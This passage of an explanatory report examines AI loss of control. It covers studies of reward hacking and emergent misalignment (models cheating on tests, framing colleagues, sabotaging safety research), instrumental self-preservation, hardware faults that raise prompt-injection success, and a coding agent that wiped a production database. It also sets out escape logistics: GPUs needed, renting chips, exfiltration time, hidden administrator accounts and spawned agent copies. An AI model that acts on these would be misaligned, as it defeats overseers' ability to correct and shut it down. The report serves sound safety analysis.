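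How the model behaves at the start matters a great deal. An exploit it tries once in a million attempts needs about 34 rounds to reach half of all attempts, and one it never tries can't become more common. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, found something similar in real training. When a model learns only from its own attempts, its existing reluctance to do harm gives it some protection, because RL can strengthen only behaviour that the model produces. Training on outputs from other sources can bypass this protection.

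Real training doesn't follow the example's rule exactly. It adjusts weights that affect many behaviours at once, and developers may notice the cheating and stop it. But cheating does grow in real models. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b in coding environments with exploitable flaws, then gave it new problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. Its cheating rate on one set of these problems rose from 3% to 38%. Versions of the model that had first learned a rule against gaming evaluations also learned to cheat.

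### Why many goals call for the same means

Cheating on a coding test is far less serious than loss of control, but an older argument connects wrong goals with the larger danger. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it usually can't achieve it once switched off, and it can often achieve more with extra money, computing power or access. A system that plans well therefore has reason to keep running and gather resources, even if nobody gave it those goals and it has no survival instinct. Researchers call these instrumental goals because they are means to some other end. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) also includes resistance to interference, because it too would help with almost any objective.

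A simple example shows why a system could have reason to avoid shutdown under many different goals. Suppose shutting down leads to one outcome, while continuing to run leaves nine others open. If the system's goal ranks all ten at random, the best outcome will be one of those nine in 90% of cases. Alex Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021.

Critics object that nobody picks an AI system's goals at random. Developers can reward a system for stopping when told to and for using few resources. A trained model may also have no goal beyond its current task, and an agent summarising a report has little use for more computing power. On this view, the argument describes an ideal planner with a fixed, far-reaching aim but does not show that training produces one.

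Defenders can accept most of this and reply that it makes safety depend on training, which can go wrong in the ways described above. A system that developers reward for stopping might learn to stop only in situations like those in training, just as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right. Companies also want agents that can finish longer jobs with less help, and in such jobs, getting past an obstacle often earns more reward than giving up. (Some researchers would avoid the problem by building systems that aren't agents at all.)

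The reply seems right, but it weakens the original argument. The argument now shows only that some advanced systems could resist being switched off if training leaves them with far-reaching goals, not that almost any advanced system will. People have to find out by experiment whether training produces such goals.

### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

The most relevant experiments test whether a model that learns to cheat in training also begins to misbehave elsewhere. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where narrow training produces bad behaviour across a much wider range of situations. If it happened reliably, a coding environment that let a model cheat would also lead it to misbehave outside coding.

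The best-known study of this is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They used coding environments from the company's own production training, so their set-up was closer to commercial practice than most. They first taught the model about certain cheats, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents that discussed them. They then trained it with RL in environments where the cheats worked, and it learned to use them. After that, the model also misbehaved on tests unrelated to the coding tasks. Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that the misbehaviour included reasoning about harmful goals, cooperating with malicious people and sabotaging safety research.

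MacDiarmid and colleagues also reduced the effect by preventing the cheating and by making safety training more varied. In a third method, "inoculation prompting", developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to wider misbehaviour. Permission probably helps because a model that cheats against its instructions is rewarded for disobedience as well as for cheating, while one that has permission is rewarded only for cheating.

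Anthropic's models and environments are private, so outsiders couldn't rerun the experiment directly. Jose and Stastny, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built an open version with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that a correct program would fail them. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers directly into it, and its instructions mentioned such tricks. Most runs lasted only 24 training steps. By the end, the models that had discovered the tricks were using them almost every time.

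Jose and Stastny then measured wider misbehaviour by averaging ten scores. Eight came from conversations that another AI system conducted and graded. Another came from a test in which the model works as a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand its role if one more human manager breaks the rules. This score is how often the model invents a violation to frame someone. The average rose as models began to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. Inoculation prompting kept the average close to that of models that hadn't cheated, as in Anthropic's study.

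They also tested whether developers could inoculate a model in advance, without changing the later training. They first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find weaknesses in tests. Judging by the model's answers, this worked, since it spoke well of reward hacking, even in debates, and rated its own cheating more favourably. But after RL it misbehaved more than a model that had never read the documents, with overall scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 without them. The ranges don't overlap, though the test covered only one model, with four or five runs for each condition. The result suggests that developers can't rely on a model's stated opinions to predict how further training will change it.

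Jose and Stastny think the original training text had already linked cheating with bad character, perhaps too strongly for a much smaller set of documents to break the link. (Stories about dangerous AI in the training text might contribute to associations of this kind, as a later section discusses.) They found some support for this in a second experiment, in which they wrote documents linking cheating to a style of moral reasoning that the model didn't already associate with it. The models that learned to cheat adopted that style.

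A team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, got less consistent results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from gpt-oss. All four learned to cheat under most settings when the instructions described the cheats and forbade them. Wider misbehaviour was uneven. Its overall rate was between 4% and 6.4% in the runs the team singled out as the worst in this set-up, and the largest model, gpt-oss-120b, showed little increase.

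The overall rate rose to 12.8% in one run with a small Olmo model that had learned about the cheats from synthetic documents. That figure is an average over six tests. In one of them the model framed its colleague in 65% of trials, and the other five averaged 2.4%. The false accusations are alarming, but a result that comes mostly from one invented scenario is weak evidence of a general change in character. Two of the four models also became more misaligned after reading the documents, before any RL, so the documents themselves may have caused some of the misalignment.

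Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in this study. A reader pointed out that the instruction inviting the model to cheat had led to the most misbehaviour on average, and the researchers agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much. Jose and Stastny did find a benefit with a different model, so the method may depend on details not yet identified.

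Khursheed and colleagues used a different set of coding environments and found even less spread. After gpt-oss-20b learned to cheat, its rate of extreme misalignment stayed near zero, and its rate of harmful actions on a test of workplace agents rose only slightly. Models that had first learned the written rules cheated about half as often as ordinary gpt-oss-20b on a set of short text tasks, even after training had rewarded them for cheating on code. What they learned from those rewards seems to have stayed fairly specific to coding tasks.

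Their experiment with harmful requests is less reassuring. gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of requests in the form of maths problems before the extra training, and to 82% after 60 steps of RL. The models that had learned the rules reached 60% after 60 steps and caught up by 120. The training hadn't erased the rules, since 92% of these models' harmful answers came after reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for example that a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The model without the rules argued this way in only 34% of cases. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that training which rewards rule-breaking could be one factor in incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

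The paper also acknowledges that its experiment was artificial. Half of each training batch used the maths disguise, and every coding environment was exploitable, which wouldn't be true of a company's normal training. The experiment tested one small model. The result shows that strong enough rewards can overcome trained rules, but not how often this happens by accident.

The reward can also come from a user's approval rather than a computer program. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 open models to please simulated users, some of whom liked harmful advice. In one example, a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model asked whether to take up smoking to stay thin, and the trained chatbot encouraged it. It gave a more cautious user healthier suggestions. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated users who would reward harmful behavior than users who wouldn't.

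In one study, larger models tended to do less harm in a simulated therapy setting. The correlation between size and harmful behaviour was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model did less harm than every smaller one. Larger models tended to do more harm in a general advice setting, where the correlation was +0.81, and in political conversations, where it was +0.72. The researchers traced the reversal to features of the environments, such as whether the instructions cast the model as a therapist. Most existing safety tests didn't predict which models would behave harmfully. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for leading systems, but the study is a good reason to doubt any general claim that bigger models are safer or more dangerous.

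### How strong is the evidence?

All these studies find that models learn to exploit flawed rewards. Their results differ on how far the misbehaviour spreads, and none shows a model escaping control. Uuk and colleagues tried to judge the wider body of research more systematically by examining 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 for evidence of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of them separately rated whether each study's test measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They used the majority rating for each question.

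| Property | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, but the behaviour might be imitation under artificial conditions |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, but rates are low |
| Agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments, or both |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies point in opposite directions |
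| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | The strongest study found evidence against it |

Their overall verdict on loss of control is "weakly plausible". This label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely the danger is, so a likely danger that nobody had tested well would get the same label. The verdicts also depend on how strictly the raters scored. For situational awareness (roughly, whether a system knows what it is and recognises the situation it is in), stricter scoring would change the verdict to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible".

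No study scored highly on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Most tests put a model in an invented situation, often one that the researchers designed to tempt it to misbehave. A model that frames a fictional colleague might not frame a real one. It might also behave well in a test and badly in a real situation that no tester thought of, so test results could understate the danger as easily as exaggerate it. Better research can solve only part of this problem. The most convincing test of whether a system could copy itself across the internet would be to let it try, and no responsible researcher would do that. Uuk and colleagues conclude that the evidence on the most dangerous properties may never get much stronger, whether or not the systems have them.

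The choice of studies probably favoured striking results, since researchers and journalists pay less attention to experiments in which nothing happens. Uuk and colleagues argue that this makes their cautious conclusion more credible, because even a selection tilted towards alarming findings didn't support a stronger one. Their argument weakens the claim that science has already demonstrated the danger, but it is weak evidence about systems released after mid-2025. The researchers themselves say that the models were a generation out of date and that several of the properties were becoming more pronounced as models improved.

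They also left out passive loss of control. They judged each property separately, so their verdicts can't show how a system's abilities and tendencies combine.

A November 2026 study by Huang and colleagues does test a combination, and it includes models released after mid-2025. Its measure of misaligned motives covers five tendencies: exploring beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, seeking power, favouring AI over people, and seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety. Self-preservation and power-seeking are the tendencies that the argument about instrumental goals predicts. However, the study doesn't solve the problem of artificial tests. Its 400 simulated cases are 20 scenarios with 20 versions of each, and because the versions differ only in surface details, the study covers closer to 20 situations than to 400.

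Still, further training aimed at the weaknesses the researchers had identified lowered failure rates in the simulations, while the models kept their general abilities. So training can reduce some of these tendencies as well as create them. When the researchers ran three of Alibaba's Qwen models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off, reasoning made the models more capable but also strengthened their misaligned motives. A company that deploys such a model can choose whether to switch reasoning on, so a model's tendencies aren't entirely settled when its training ends.

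## What part does hardware play?

A company that switches on step-by-step reasoning also needs more computing power, because the model writes far more before it answers and chips have to compute every word. Hardware can affect loss of control in four distinct ways. A chip can break and corrupt the model's work. Plentiful chips can make a system more capable and let many copies of it run at once. A shortage of chips can leave an escaped copy with nowhere to run. And people can stop a system by cutting off its machines or its electricity.

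### When a chip makes a mistake

Computers store each weight as a string of bits (ones and zeros). Radiation, an ageing component or a manufacturing defect can flip a bit. According to *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), a fault in a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, may have no effect on the output, crash the program or change the output without warning. Engineers call this last outcome silent data corruption.

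Data centres use error-correcting memory, which can typically repair one flipped bit and detect two. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, explain that three or more flips can escape detection, and that this memory doesn't protect against errors that a chip makes while calculating or that arise on an unprotected connection.

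The damage depends heavily on which bit flips. Developers often train models with 16-bit numbers that have one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the scale) and seven for finer detail. If the number is 0.5, a single flip could have any of these effects:

| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest detail bit | 0.504 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

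When Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits during the training of a small language model, only flips in the exponent bits measurably affected how well it predicted text afterwards. Flips in the highest exponent bits produced invalid values, which can spread through the calculations and stop training.

Large training runs show roughly how often hardware fails. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, but only six of the interruptions to silent data corruption. Altenbernd and colleagues report that Google's Gemini team had disruptions from silent corruption every one to two weeks.

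*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that numerical errors or silent data corruption caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, in a newer Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. This category is broader than the one in the Llama 3 report, so the rise from six to 37 doesn't show that the problem got worse.

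Both counts leave out corruption that nobody noticed. Data from the Chinese company ByteDance hint at how often hardware may fail without an explicit fault signal. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that over three months on 9,600 GPUs, the company's monitoring system detected 38,236 failures with such a signal and 5,948 without one, though some of the latter may have been software problems.

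### Can a random fault turn a model against people?

A fault during training could in principle change what a model learns. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes training models on 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests because of silent errors. Most of the errors were small. The models ended up with different weights from models trained on healthy machines but predicted text about equally well. During further training of existing models, some of the faulty machines caused sudden jumps in prediction error, a few of which ruined the model.

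The most harmful hardware faults can be hard to notice. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into different parts of two small models. In much of the network, an error caused a large disturbance that faded as training went on. Errors in the calculations that determine which earlier words the model draws on caused little disturbance at first but left the most damage at the end. A developer who watched only for sudden disturbances could miss these errors.

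These studies measured prediction error, not whether the models had become more deceptive or more inclined to seek power. A fault might push a model towards a bad tendency without changing its prediction error. But any other random element in training, such as the order of the examples, could do the same, and there is no obvious reason why a flipped bit would be more likely to cause harmful changes than harmless ones.

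Hardware faults can also affect a finished model. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in models at increasing rates. On maths problems, low rates led to fluent answers with faulty reasoning. As the rate rose, the models began to mix languages or stop early, and then produced gibberish. On programming tasks the change was abrupt, and above about one flipped bit in a billion, every corrupted answer was gibberish.

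Wen and colleagues give a typical bit-flip rate for error-corrected data centre memory of between one in a trillion and one in 100 billion. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, has 112 billion bits, so at the higher rate it would have about one flipped bit, compared with 112 at the rate where the programming answers collapsed.

Some models tolerate far more flipped bits. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on a small model with about three in every 10,000 bits flipped, and the model's output collapsed in only 26 of them. The number format probably explains much of the difference. That model's weights were 8-bit whole numbers, which have no exponent, so no single flip could make a weight extremely large.

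In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of whether random faults make agents misbehave. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits in a single weight and left it corrupted for the whole task. They compared more than 4,300 of these runs with more than 2,400 normal ones, using three open models with 27 to 30 billion parameters.

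The most conspicuous failure was a "token storm", in which the model repeated one token (a word or part of a word) until it reached its output limit. Agents never recovered from token storms, although they sometimes noticed that a malformed command had failed and corrected it. In a few subtler faults, the agent stayed fluent and gave valid commands but misread a number, changed a transaction without good reason or sent a warning to the wrong place.

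Rubey and colleagues also put the agents in invented workplace scenarios designed to tempt them into harmful acts. With faults, the rate of harmful acts rose from 33.3% to 42.2% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6, but fell from 5.6% to 3.4% for Qwen3.8 and from 5.6% to 4.5% for IBM's Granite 4.1. The fault-free percentages all match whole numbers out of 18, so there may have been few distinct cases, and the changes could easily be noise. Rubey and colleagues call for stricter statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation.

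Another of their results, which is harder to dismiss, concerns prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. The researchers picked one random fault that had led an agent to obey such an instruction, then ran the model with that fault through the full set of tests. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31%, while the model did its normal tasks about as well as before. In one group of tasks, attacks succeeded 92% of the time, up from 57%. The researchers chose this fault because it had caused a failure, so the result shows that such faults exist but not how common they are.

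So a random fault can weaken a restraint without destroying the model's abilities. Creating a new purpose is much harder. A plan to evade human overseers depends on many weights working together, and training produces that kind of coordination through an enormous number of small adjustments. A misprint in a cookery book can turn 5 grams of salt into 50, but it won't add a chapter on poisoning the guests. In the prompt injection tests, the harmful purpose came from the attacker, and the fault only made the agent more likely to go along with it. (An attacker who could choose which bits to flip might do far more damage, but that would be sabotage and not a worn-out chip.)

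Machines that move, such as driverless cars, also depend on sensors and on actuators such as motors and brakes, any of which can fail. A faulty sensor can produce behaviour that looks deliberate, because the rest of the system still works and pursues its usual goal using false information.

Faulty sensor readings contributed to two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. A sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and an automatic system, which wasn't AI, repeatedly pushed it down while the pilots tried to pull it up. Boeing had designed the system to act on a single sensor, so the hardware fault was deadly only in combination with a design choice. An actuator can also fail, and then a correct command to stop may have no effect, whether it comes from software or a person.

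Engineers have good ways to handle hardware faults, including duplicate sensors and manual overrides. Barrett and colleagues note that traditional hazard analysis has worked particularly well where investigators can trace a failure to a broken component. They think it suits AI less well because AI systems learn and adapt.

### More chips, more capability and more copies

Working hardware probably contributes more to the danger than broken hardware. Developers use more chips to train larger models on more data, which has been one of the main ways of making models more capable. The chips therefore help provide the abilities a system would need to achieve a harmful goal, though they don't give it the goal. The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters and needed about 16,000 GPUs, and Salpekar and colleagues say that later models have used 100,000 to 200,000.

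Chips also determine how many copies of a model can run. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the weights of the largest Llama 3 model take up:

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes (GB)

The GPUs that trained the model had 80 GB of memory each, so holding its weights takes at least 11 of them. Suppose each copy gets 16, which leaves room for the text it is working on. The 16,384 GPUs used in training could then run 1,024 copies. If each copy worked at the speed of one person, but for 168 hours a week instead of 40, the copies would do the work of about 4,300 full-time employees. If each took ten actions an hour that a human should check, reviewers would have about 246,000 checks to do a day.

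The example is crude. One set of chips can usually handle many conversations at once, so the real number of parallel workers could be much higher, and much of their work might be useless. But the example shows how a company could end up with more AI work than it can supervise just by running a finished model on more machines, without changing the model's weights or goals.

### Where could an escaped copy run?

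The same arithmetic limits escape, because a model that copied its weights out of its developer's data centre would still need hardware to run on. The table shows how much memory the weights alone require and the fewest 80 GB GPUs that could hold them. Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves memory but usually costs some quality.

| Model size | 16 bits per parameter | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
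| 27 billion parameters | 54 GB, 1 GPU | 27 GB, 1 GPU | 13.5 GB, 1 GPU |
| 405 billion | 810 GB, 11 GPUs | 405 GB, 6 GPUs | 203 GB, 3 GPUs |
| 2 trillion | 4,000 GB, 50 GPUs | 2,000 GB, 25 GPUs | 1,000 GB, 13 GPUs |

A large model could run on less powerful machines, but very slowly. With a simple model, the machine reads all the weights for each token it produces. If an ordinary computer had enough memory for 810 GB of weights and could read 100 GB a second, each token would take about eight seconds, and a 500-token step in a task would take more than an hour. Many newer models are faster because they use only part of their weights for each token, but the machine still has to store all of them.

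The weights also have to leave the developer's network. Sending 4,000 GB over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about nine hours, so a developer who monitors outgoing traffic has some time to notice.

Still, this is a weaker barrier than the size of training clusters suggests. Fifty GPUs are a tiny fraction of 100,000, and companies rent them out by the hour. At an assumed $3 per GPU per hour, renting 16 would cost about $420,000 a year. An escaped system might find it harder to get that money, pass the rental company's identity checks and avoid attention than to find available chips. Hardware would limit its growth much more, because training a successor on the same scale would take thousands of chips for weeks, which is difficult to hide.

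The barrier is also getting lower. Qwen3.6, one of the models that Rubey and colleagues tested, has 27 billion parameters, and its developer advertises "flagship-level coding". At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would fit on a good gaming graphics card. Models this small still make plenty of mistakes. Even without hardware faults, Qwen3.6 got 75.6% of the smart-home tasks exactly right. On common benchmarks, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the leading closed ones by an estimated 3 to 12 months. Many organisations with a few servers can therefore run a model close to the best. The short lag doesn't mean that leading capabilities will soon fit on a laptop, because the best open-weight models are much larger than 27 billion parameters.

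Copies of an open-weight model are already on computers that its developer doesn't control, so whether it could escape is irrelevant. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that people can use and modify such models with little oversight, which makes problems harder to detect.

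A system may not need to move its weights. An agent's harness can run on a cheap rented computer and send each request to the model in its developer's data centre. The developer can stop that agent by closing its account, if it knows which one that is. An agent could also misuse the machines it already runs on. A later section examines incidents from 2026, including agents' use of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

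### Switches, licences and location checks

Every AI system needs electricity, so people can stop any system whose machines they can find and reach. Training runs routinely stop and restart. The Llama 3 run was interrupted every few hours but still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, because the software regularly saved its progress and could resume from the last save.

Resilience to hardware failures makes partial shutdowns less useful, though. Salpekar and colleagues describe a training method that divides the GPUs into groups, each with a full copy of the model. If a server fails, its group drops out and restarts while the others keep training. The method is designed for hardware failures, but it would respond the same way if an engineer cut power to one rack out of concern about the model. To stop the whole job, someone has to stop the software that coordinates the groups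 or cut power to every building involved.

Some researchers and politicians want controls in the chips themselves. In one proposal, a chip would need a fresh digital licence from time to time and would slow down or stop without it. This would let an authority disable chips it couldn't physically reach. It would also make the licensing keys a target, since anyone who stole them could shut down hospitals and banks along with AI developers. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them.

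Location checks are further along. In a typical design, a server in a known place sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. A late answer proves much less, because the network may be slow. In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced a bill, the Chip Security Act, to require location checks on exported AI chips, and later that year Nvidia announced optional software that can help customers locate theirs. Location checks are mainly meant to catch smugglers. They can reveal that a chip is in the wrong country, but not that an escaped model is running on it.

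A switch of any kind helps only if someone knows when to use it. Somani and colleagues found no agreement on the best warning signs of loss of control, and no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects the problem. By then, copies of the system may be running in several countries, and cutting power to one data centre would not stop the copies elsewhere.

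The person who controls the shutdown switch must also be able to afford to use it. Suppose that shutting down a widely used system for an hour costs $20 million, and that a successful escape would cost $2 billion. If the shutdown would certainly prevent the escape, it is worth the money whenever the chance of an escape is above 1%. But if only one alarm in 200 is real, acting on every alarm costs $4 billion for each escape prevented.

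In practice nobody knows these numbers well. The company also has an incentive to avoid shutting the AI down, because it would lose revenue in a needless shutdown, while other people would bear much of the harm from an escape. Switching off also does more damage as hospitals, payment systems and other services come to depend on the AI. Nobody may therefore dare to use even a switch that works perfectly, and that problem begins with decisions about deployment.

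### Why a robot body isn't necessary

An AI system can do a great deal of harm without a body. With the right access, it can send money, delete records, break into other computers and persuade people to act for it. It can also cause physical effects through equipment that people have already connected to a network, such as the valves in a water treatment plant. Access to those valves would be more dangerous than a humanoid body with no permissions.

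Robots would let an AI do physical work without human cooperation. They could injure people directly, guard a building or stop someone from reaching a power switch. They could also repair the machines that the AI runs on, which may matter more in the long run.

Failure rates from training runs show how much AI depends on people to repair and replace hardware. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each interruption permanently disabled one server and nobody replaced it, half the servers would be gone in about 300 days. The real decline would be slower, because software caused some of the interruptions and a restart fixed others. But a data centre also needs working cooling and a steady electricity supply, and people maintain both.

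At present, an AI system that lost all human help would probably not keep running for many years. Capable repair robots, and factories to make spare parts and new chips, would remove that limit. Until those exist, people can let the machines fail, but only if the technicians who replace the parts know that something is wrong.

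## How do deployment choices make loss of control more or less likely?

The organisation that deploys a model decides what it may do, and the same weights can be fairly harmless in one deployment and dangerous in another. These decisions are also easier to reverse than most of what goes into an AI system. For example, an organisation can cancel an agent's password in minutes, while retraining a large model can take weeks.

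### Criticality, access and permissions

Bengio and colleagues identify three features of a deployment environment that affect the risk of losing control. Criticality is the importance of the systems the AI interacts with, and it is high for power grids, financial systems and cloud computing platforms. Access is what the AI can reach, and permissions are what someone has authorised it to do.

How critical a deployment is depends on the AI system's task as well as its setting. Stix and colleagues give the example of two AI systems in the same army, one that scans archive documents and one that helps select targets. A malfunction would do far more damage in the targeting system, even if it were no more likely there.

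Access and permissions are easy to confuse. A system can post on a social media site only if someone has given it both access, meaning a connection to the site, and permission, meaning the authority to post there. With access alone, it might be able to read the site but not post.

A system may also be able to do things that nobody has authorised. The coding agent that wiped a company's production database had instructions not to change anything, but nothing outside the model enforced them. A limit that exists only in a model's instructions works only if the model tends to follow instructions, which is often in doubt. If the database itself blocks the command, it matters much less whether the model follows instructions, although a capable model might still find a way round the block.

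### Apollo's procedure

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research base a procedure for deployers on these features. They recommend repeating it at set intervals and whenever the risk changes, for example when a more capable model replaces the old one.

The deployer first asks whether the setting is high-stakes. A setting is high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm, and if the setting is so complex, or leaves so little time to respond, that one failure could quickly set off others. Examples include critical infrastructure, military operations, and AI research and development. Under this approach, the deployer would refuse a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

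Whether or not the setting is high-stakes, the deployer should then look for cascading failures, in which a fault in one system spreads to others. Stix and colleagues suggest threat modelling (working out in advance how things could go wrong) and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). An analyst might begin by listing everything that reads the agent's output or relies on something the agent can change. For each item, the analyst would ask what would happen if the output were wrong or stopped arriving, then repeat the question for whatever depends on that item. The analyst could also check whether the tools for repairing a failure would still work during it.

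A Facebook outage in October 2021 showed why that last check matters, though it had nothing to do with AI. During routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command that accidentally disconnected the company's data centres from one another. An auditing tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug. Facebook went offline, and its engineers lost many of the internal tools they would normally have used to fix the problem. Some had to travel to the data centres, and the outage lasted about six hours. An AI agent with permission to run the same command could have caused the same outage without any ill intent.

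The deployer next decides what access and permissions to give the system. For each channel, the deployer asks whether the task needs it and what else the system could do with it. Permissions should follow the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security that a person or program gets only the permissions a task requires. The deployer should also consider how each permission affects oversight, because an agent that may run any code on a computer can do a great deal without its user knowing.

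Stix and colleagues apply the procedure to an invented agent that manages someone's email. The first plan gives it the mail system, the calendar, the internet and the user's files, and lets it read, send and delete messages and download attachments. They remove internet access because the agent can reply to emails without it. They also remove permission to delete, since archiving tidies an inbox just as well and the user can undo it. Then they narrow what is left:

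- The agent might attach a confidential file to a message. The user can limit it to one folder, or approve each email before it goes out.
- It might reveal a private appointment. A calendar that shows only free and busy times prevents this.
- It might repeat the contents of one conversation in another. The user can let it see only the current thread, though this makes it less useful.
- It might download malware. The user can forbid attachments or allow only safer file types.

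The example deliberately leaves out attackers, a large omission for email. Prompt injection could make an agent that reads and sends mail pass information to a stranger, even without internet access. Requiring human approval before sending is the best protection on the list, but it uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Deployers also cannot fully follow the procedure. Stix and colleagues ask them to consider every action that a form of access could enable, but nobody can list everything an agent could do with a command line and an internet connection. This is a good reason to start with almost no permissions and add them as the work requires, because a deployer who starts by granting everything has to foresee each danger in order to remove it.

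A more serious worry is that a capable system could persuade people to widen its permissions. Stix and colleagues include this among the checks for both access and permissions, and they concede that future systems might talk or pressure people into it, or get around the limits in ways nobody can yet foresee. The persuasion needn't involve deceit. For example, an engineer whose agent has stopped three times to ask for a password may grant it full access because the agent truthfully reports that this would speed up the job.

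A deployer can make it harder for an agent to persuade people to give it extra permissions by leaving the decision to someone who never talks to the agent, and by making those permissions expire when the task ends. The deployer can also make some limits impossible to change while the agent is running. These are ordinary precautions against human fraud. As in a bank, requiring approval provides no protection if the approver signs every request without checking it.

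### One model in two jobs

Bengio and colleagues contrast a system that has access to cloud computing with a customer-service chatbot. The comparison is useful because both could use the same model.

Suppose an online furniture shop uses one model as both a chatbot and an engineering agent. The chatbot answers questions, sees the order of the customer it is talking to, and can give refunds of up to £50. The engineering agent maintains the shop's software and has administrator credentials for the cloud account where the whole business runs. The table shows what a single bad action could do in each job.

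| Bad action | Chatbot | Engineering agent | Setting that makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving false information | A customer gets bad advice | An engineer believes that tests have passed and releases faulty code | Criticality of the work that relies on the answer |
| Spending money | A £50 refund | Hundreds of rented servers | Permission to spend, and the limit on it |
| Leaking data | One customer's order | The whole customer database | Access to data |
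| Deleting data | Nothing to delete | The order database, and any backups under the same credentials | Permission to delete, and access to backups |
| Creating a login | Not possible | A second administrator account that still works after the shop cancels the first | Permission to manage accounts |
| Starting more agents | Not possible | New machines that run copies of the harness and keep calling the model | Access to cloud computing |

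The last two rows matter most for loss of control because they affect whether people can recover. Losing the order database might do the shop more damage than a hidden administrator account would, but everyone would notice at once, and a separate backup would restore it. With a hidden account, the agent could undo each attempt to shut it out. If the shop only rents the model, the agent still couldn't copy its own weights, because they would be on the developer's machines.

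For this shop, the engineering agent is clearly more dangerous than the chatbot, but not in every respect. Unlike the agent, the chatbot can talk with thousands of strangers. It could mislead many of them in the same way, and the shop might find out only when complaints arrived.

A rough calculation shows how much the settings matter. Suppose a run in either job has a 0.1% chance of ending in the most expensive action available. The expected loss per run is 5p if that action is a £50 refund, and £2,000 if it does £2 million of damage to the shop's systems. The shop could move its backups to a separate account, cap spending and withdraw permission to create logins. If that reduced the worst case to £20,000, the expected loss would fall to £20 per run, with no change to the model.

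These restrictions also make the agent less useful. Suppose the agent makes 200 changes a day and an engineer needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take ten hours a day, and the shop would gain little from the agent. If only ten of the changes touch live systems or customer data, checking those takes half an hour. The shop can keep most of the benefit if it can reliably identify those ten.

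Often the costs are harder to avoid. An agent that defends a network against attackers may need to act in seconds, before anyone could approve its response. Bengio and colleagues warn that deployers may cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop, and that keeping AI out of critical settings may mean losing real benefits there. Stix and colleagues expect the pressure to grow as systems improve, and they doubt that their restrictions will hold in the long run. (Competition and gradual delegation are a large part of the next section.)

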